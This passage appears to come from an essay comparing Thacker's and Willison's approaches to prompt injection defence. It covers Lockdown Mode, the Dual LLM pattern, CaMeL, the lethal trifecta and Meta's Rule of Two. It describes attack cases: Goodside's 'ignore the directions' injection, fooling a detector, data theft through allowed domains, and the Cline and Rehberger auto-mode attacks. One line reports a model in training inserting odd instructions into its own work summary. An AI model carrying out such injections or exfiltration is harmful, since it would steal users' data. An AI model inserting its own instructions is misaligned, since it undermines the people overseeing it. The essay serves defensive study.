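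Claude Code's real users seem to find the prompts tiresome too. By June 2026, 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Thacker (2024) made a similar prediction in *The Three Categories of AI Agent Auth*, where he expected some consumers to simply give agents access to their computers and accounts until a better solution appeared.

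An email assistant that asks only before sending a message would interrupt its user far less often, which should help, but probably not enough. The testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts.

Other differences probably matter more. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and a shell command is harder to judge than the name of a recipient. Someone who asked for a summary may well be surprised by a request to email a stranger. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. People may think harder about a plan, but they may also reject one because it is inefficient or not what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

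People are therefore likely to do better than 13.6% with occasional emails, but the study didn't test this. An attacker could also make the decision harder by adding a recipient or a paragraph to a message the user already meant to send. Web requests are probably closer to the shell commands, since few people could tell whether a long URL contains their data. Thacker's option of removing the tool looks much safer for web requests than his option of asking the user.

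Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that people review actions badly. Willison notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous actions through. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so some of the most suspicious sessions may end up with the weaker reviewer. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

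### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT is a deterministic control, meaning that ordinary code enforces it in the same way whatever the model has read. It doesn't rely on the user or a model to recognise an attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it for organisations in February, and the company began extending it to personal accounts in June.

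In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This comes close to Thacker's most secure fix for the third leak. The mode also restricts images in ordinary answers, which addresses the first leak.

Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT considerably. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be old or missing, ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and deep research and agent mode are off. OpenAI offers the mode to people who handle sensitive data, and said in February that most users don't need it. A user can turn it off for a single chat, perhaps when a web page makes the restriction inconvenient.

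OpenAI does not guarantee that data can't escape. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, and administrators of managed workspaces can leave connected apps switched on. For those apps, OpenAI advises administrators to allow actions that change something only if they are confident that no attacker could see the result. Superhuman's list of allowed sites did not rule that out. Whether an attacker could see the result seems a better guide than whether the app's maker is trustworthy.

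### Testing

Thacker calls continual testing the most important mitigation in the guide, because a developer has no other way to know whether the rest work. He recommends penetration tests, in which a company pays someone to attack its product, and eventually a bug bounty programme. He has a financial interest in both, since he sells penetration tests and earns money from bug bounties.

The failures of 2026 still mostly support Thacker. Superhuman, Microsoft and Anthropic had each built roughly the right kind of control, and outside researchers found the gaps by attacking the finished products. Meta's flaw needed much less expertise to find. A tester could have asked the assistant to link an account to an address that didn't belong to the account's owner, then checked whether a code arrived.

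## Where Thacker and Simon Willison agree and differ

Thacker's 2023 primer suggests Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, which splits an assistant into two language models, for products that need powerful tools. Thacker adds that Willison's doubt about using AI to mitigate prompt injection "is contested". They still agree about architecture but differ on what to expect from AI defences.

### How Willison came to distrust AI defences

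In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions and write "Haha pwned!!" instead. GPT-3 wrote it, even after Goodside added a warning about such tricks to the prompt. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, because developers were joining trusted and untrusted text as careless programmers do in SQL queries. Willison (2025) credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term four months before he did.

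Willison at first hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query for prompt injection. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought an equivalent would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time.

Some people suggested having a second model look for attacks. Willison's first post includes a reply from Marco Buono, who wrote a message telling the detector to report no injection, which it did. Seven months later, Thacker described a "polyglot" attack that exploits the same weakness. In a May 2023 talk, Willison said that if developers had stopped SQL injection only 99% of the time, nobody's data would be safe.

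### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design that still works if an attacker takes over one of the models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, passes references between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

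1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and calls the result `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
5. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
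6. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, which it has never seen either.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. Willison lets the quarantined model's answer pass back to the privileged model only if ordinary code can check it, as with a choice from a fixed list of categories.

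That exception would not help Thacker's AI security analyst. "Harmless" is a valid category, so an attacker who can make the quarantined model choose it will get past the check.

An attacker can also still deceive the user. Willison imagined a hijacked summary containing scrambled private data and instructions to paste it into a website to see a funny picture of a monkey. He also worried that a single programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model, and called his own solution "pretty bad".

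### CaMeL

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in the pattern and published a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the gap with the example of a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to find it. Anyone who can write in the notes can make that model return a different address, and the controller will send the document there. The attacker has changed a value in the plan without changing the plan's steps. A parameterised query has a similar limit, since it doesn't check whether the name in it is the right one.

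In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before sending the document, it checks the address against a policy, which is a deterministic control. It sends the document if the user already trusts the address, and can ask the user first if the address is unknown. Willison said CaMeL was the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

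The DeepMind paper says that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, but that prompt injection is not fully solved. Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users may tire of the questions. The design also makes some tasks harder, because the privileged model has to plan without reading the mail. That works much better for "send Bob the document" than for "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the right action depends on what is in the messages.

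### Where they agree

In *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection*, Willison (2023) told developers to assume that no fix was coming. He said they should assume that anyone who can get text into the system can trigger every action the model can take, and therefore limit the "blast radius", the damage a successful attack can do. Thacker reached the same conclusion in November 2025, when he put architecture ahead of "a list of rules we hope the model follows". But he still tells developers to write the rules, a practice Willison calls "prompt begging" and considers a waste of time.

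Willison's examples also give some support to Thacker's view of prompt injection as a delivery mechanism. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 cases of data theft from AI products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. Willison says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Thacker recommends this kind of repair, which leaves the model as vulnerable to injection as before. But Willison's list covers only exfiltration, where there is always a route to block, so it can't confirm Thacker's 95% figure for prompt injection in general.

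### What counts as prompt injection

Thacker defines prompt injection very broadly in his February 2025 guide: "Prompt injection is when untrusted data enters an AI system." Taken literally, this covers every public chatbot, even if nobody has attacked it. Willison uses the term for a class of attacks on applications that join untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, which he defines as an attack on the safety filters built into a model.

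Like Willison, Thacker separates prompt injection from jailbreaking, which he treats as a flaw in the model that most bug bounty programmes won't pay for. But they classify some cases differently. Thacker's guide counts it as prompt injection when a user gets an image generator to produce nude pictures. Willison would probably call that jailbreaking, unless the ban on nudity was in a prompt the developer had added to the user's request. He accepts that the two overlap in such cases.

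The distinction matters to someone buying a detector. Willison warns that a product trained on jailbreaks might block a request for a napalm recipe but let through an emailed instruction for the assistant to forward the latest sales figures. His definition is more useful for choosing a detector. Thacker's is useful earlier, when a developer is listing all the places where a stranger's text could get in.

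Willison doesn't always keep to his own definition. In September 2026 he discussed "self-generated prompt injections" (*163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*), in which an OpenAI model in training added odd instructions to a summary of its own work, with no text supplied by an outsider.

### How much to expect from filters

Thacker writes in his primer that two defensive tools, Nvidia's NeMo and Protect AI's Rebuff, had shown significant progress and could add a layer of protection. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of such products. When OpenAI described the overlapping protections in its Atlas browser in October 2025, he worried that they would create a false sense of security.

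He makes one possible exception for a model that warns users when they seem to be copying private data into a strange website. An overcautious warning does little harm, but a filter that blocks too much makes the product useless.

Thacker and Willison disagree about filters less than they seem to. A filter that stops 99% of attacks is worth having if the remaining 1% can't do much damage, and Thacker recommends filters alongside limits on tools. Willison's objection applies to developers who install a filter and then feel safe giving the model more access. Thacker's guide doesn't encourage this, but its long list of mitigations could make it easy for developers to choose only the convenient ones.

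### Asking the user or building a sandbox

Thacker often relies on user confirmation. In 2023 Willison called it the best defence then available, but predicted that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Anthropic's 2026 study of permission prompts largely supported this prediction.

For coding agents, Willison prefers a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network, whatever the agent tries to do. One of his examples is Snowflake's Cortex agent, which could run commands from a list of safe ones without approval. The list included `cat`, which normally displays a file. An attacker hid a download inside a `cat` command, and the agent ran the malware. Willison concludes that designers should assume any command can do whatever the process running it is allowed to do.

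A sandbox's list of approved domains can also leave a way to steal data. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own. PromptArmor found that an injection could give the agent the attacker's Anthropic access key and have it upload the victim's files to the attacker's account. Superhuman's list of image sites had the same weakness.

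A sandbox is also less useful for an email assistant, which has to write to people outside the sandbox. It is hard to avoid asking the user about some messages, and even CaMeL can ask when it doesn't recognise the recipient.

### Two agents and two tests

Willison's best-known rule, the lethal trifecta, is that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. In his two-part test, Thacker asks only whether a product has untrusted input and impactful functionality.

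Suppose an agent tidies a company's shared folders. It reads documents from outside and can delete files, but can't send anything out. An attacker could put an instruction to delete the accounts in one of those documents. Under Thacker's test the agent is at risk, because deleting a file changes something. It doesn't have Willison's full trifecta, because it can't send data out. Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only exfiltration.

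Another agent reads private mail and fetches web pages. It is dangerous by both tests. The inbox contains both private data and untrusted content, and web requests can send that data out. The trifecta is more helpful here because it shows the developer what to remove. If the agent loses its web access and has no other way to send data, an outsider can't use it to steal the mail.

Under Thacker's test, access to the mail would still be a risk even if the system had no way to send data out. That makes sense when the attacker is the user, because a customer who talks a chatbot into revealing someone else's order can read it on the screen.

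### The Agents Rule of Two

On 31 October 2025 Meta published a rule that tries to cover both agents. As Willison quotes it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision, such as human approval. Willison liked the rule "a lot", mainly because it covers changing state, which the trifecta leaves out.

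He soon noticed that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as "safe", although it could do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" meant any system that matters to the user's security. An agent without access to such systems could change things only where it did no serious damage, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

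With that explanation, the rule works sensibly for the agent that tidies folders. The agent has all three properties, and so requires supervision, if the company needs the files, but only two if they are disposable copies. However, the developer has to recognise that files can be sensitive even when they contain no secrets, and Willison himself first read the rule differently.

Two days after writing about Meta's rule, Willison praised a simpler scheme by Tim Kellogg. Developers mark a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, then avoid combining red and blue tools. Kellogg's scheme is very close to the test Thacker had published in 2023.

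An attack on Cline, a coding tool, shows why an AI system's ability to change files needs attention separately from its access to secrets. Cline used Claude to sort problem reports on GitHub, where anyone could file one. The researcher Adnan Khan found that a report's title could make Claude install a package containing an attacker's code. The sorting job had no access to the keys for publishing new versions, so its developers had apparently followed least privilege. But it shared stored files with the job that did have the keys, and an attacker could steal them by first replacing those files. Cline was slow to deal with Khan's warning, and someone published an unauthorised version of the tool.

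### How Willison's view moved in 2026

In 2026 Willison came closer to Thacker's view on resistant models. After the public email challenge in June, he credited the labs' training but still advised against deployments that risked irreversible damage. In August he accepted that Claude Code's auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval.

He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and described an attack he didn't think any version of auto mode could stop. In this attack, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download tool is malicious and steals whatever data it can reach. Because the step looks like ordinary setup work, a reviewer that checks whether the agent is doing what the user asked is unlikely to flag it.

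Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Claude Code unpacked an archive and ran code that loaded a standard Python component, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs Claude detected the malware and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked that command. This was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude had not followed any hostile instructions. Willison still endorsed Rehberger's advice to run such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no valuable credentials, which limits the damage however the malicious code gets in.
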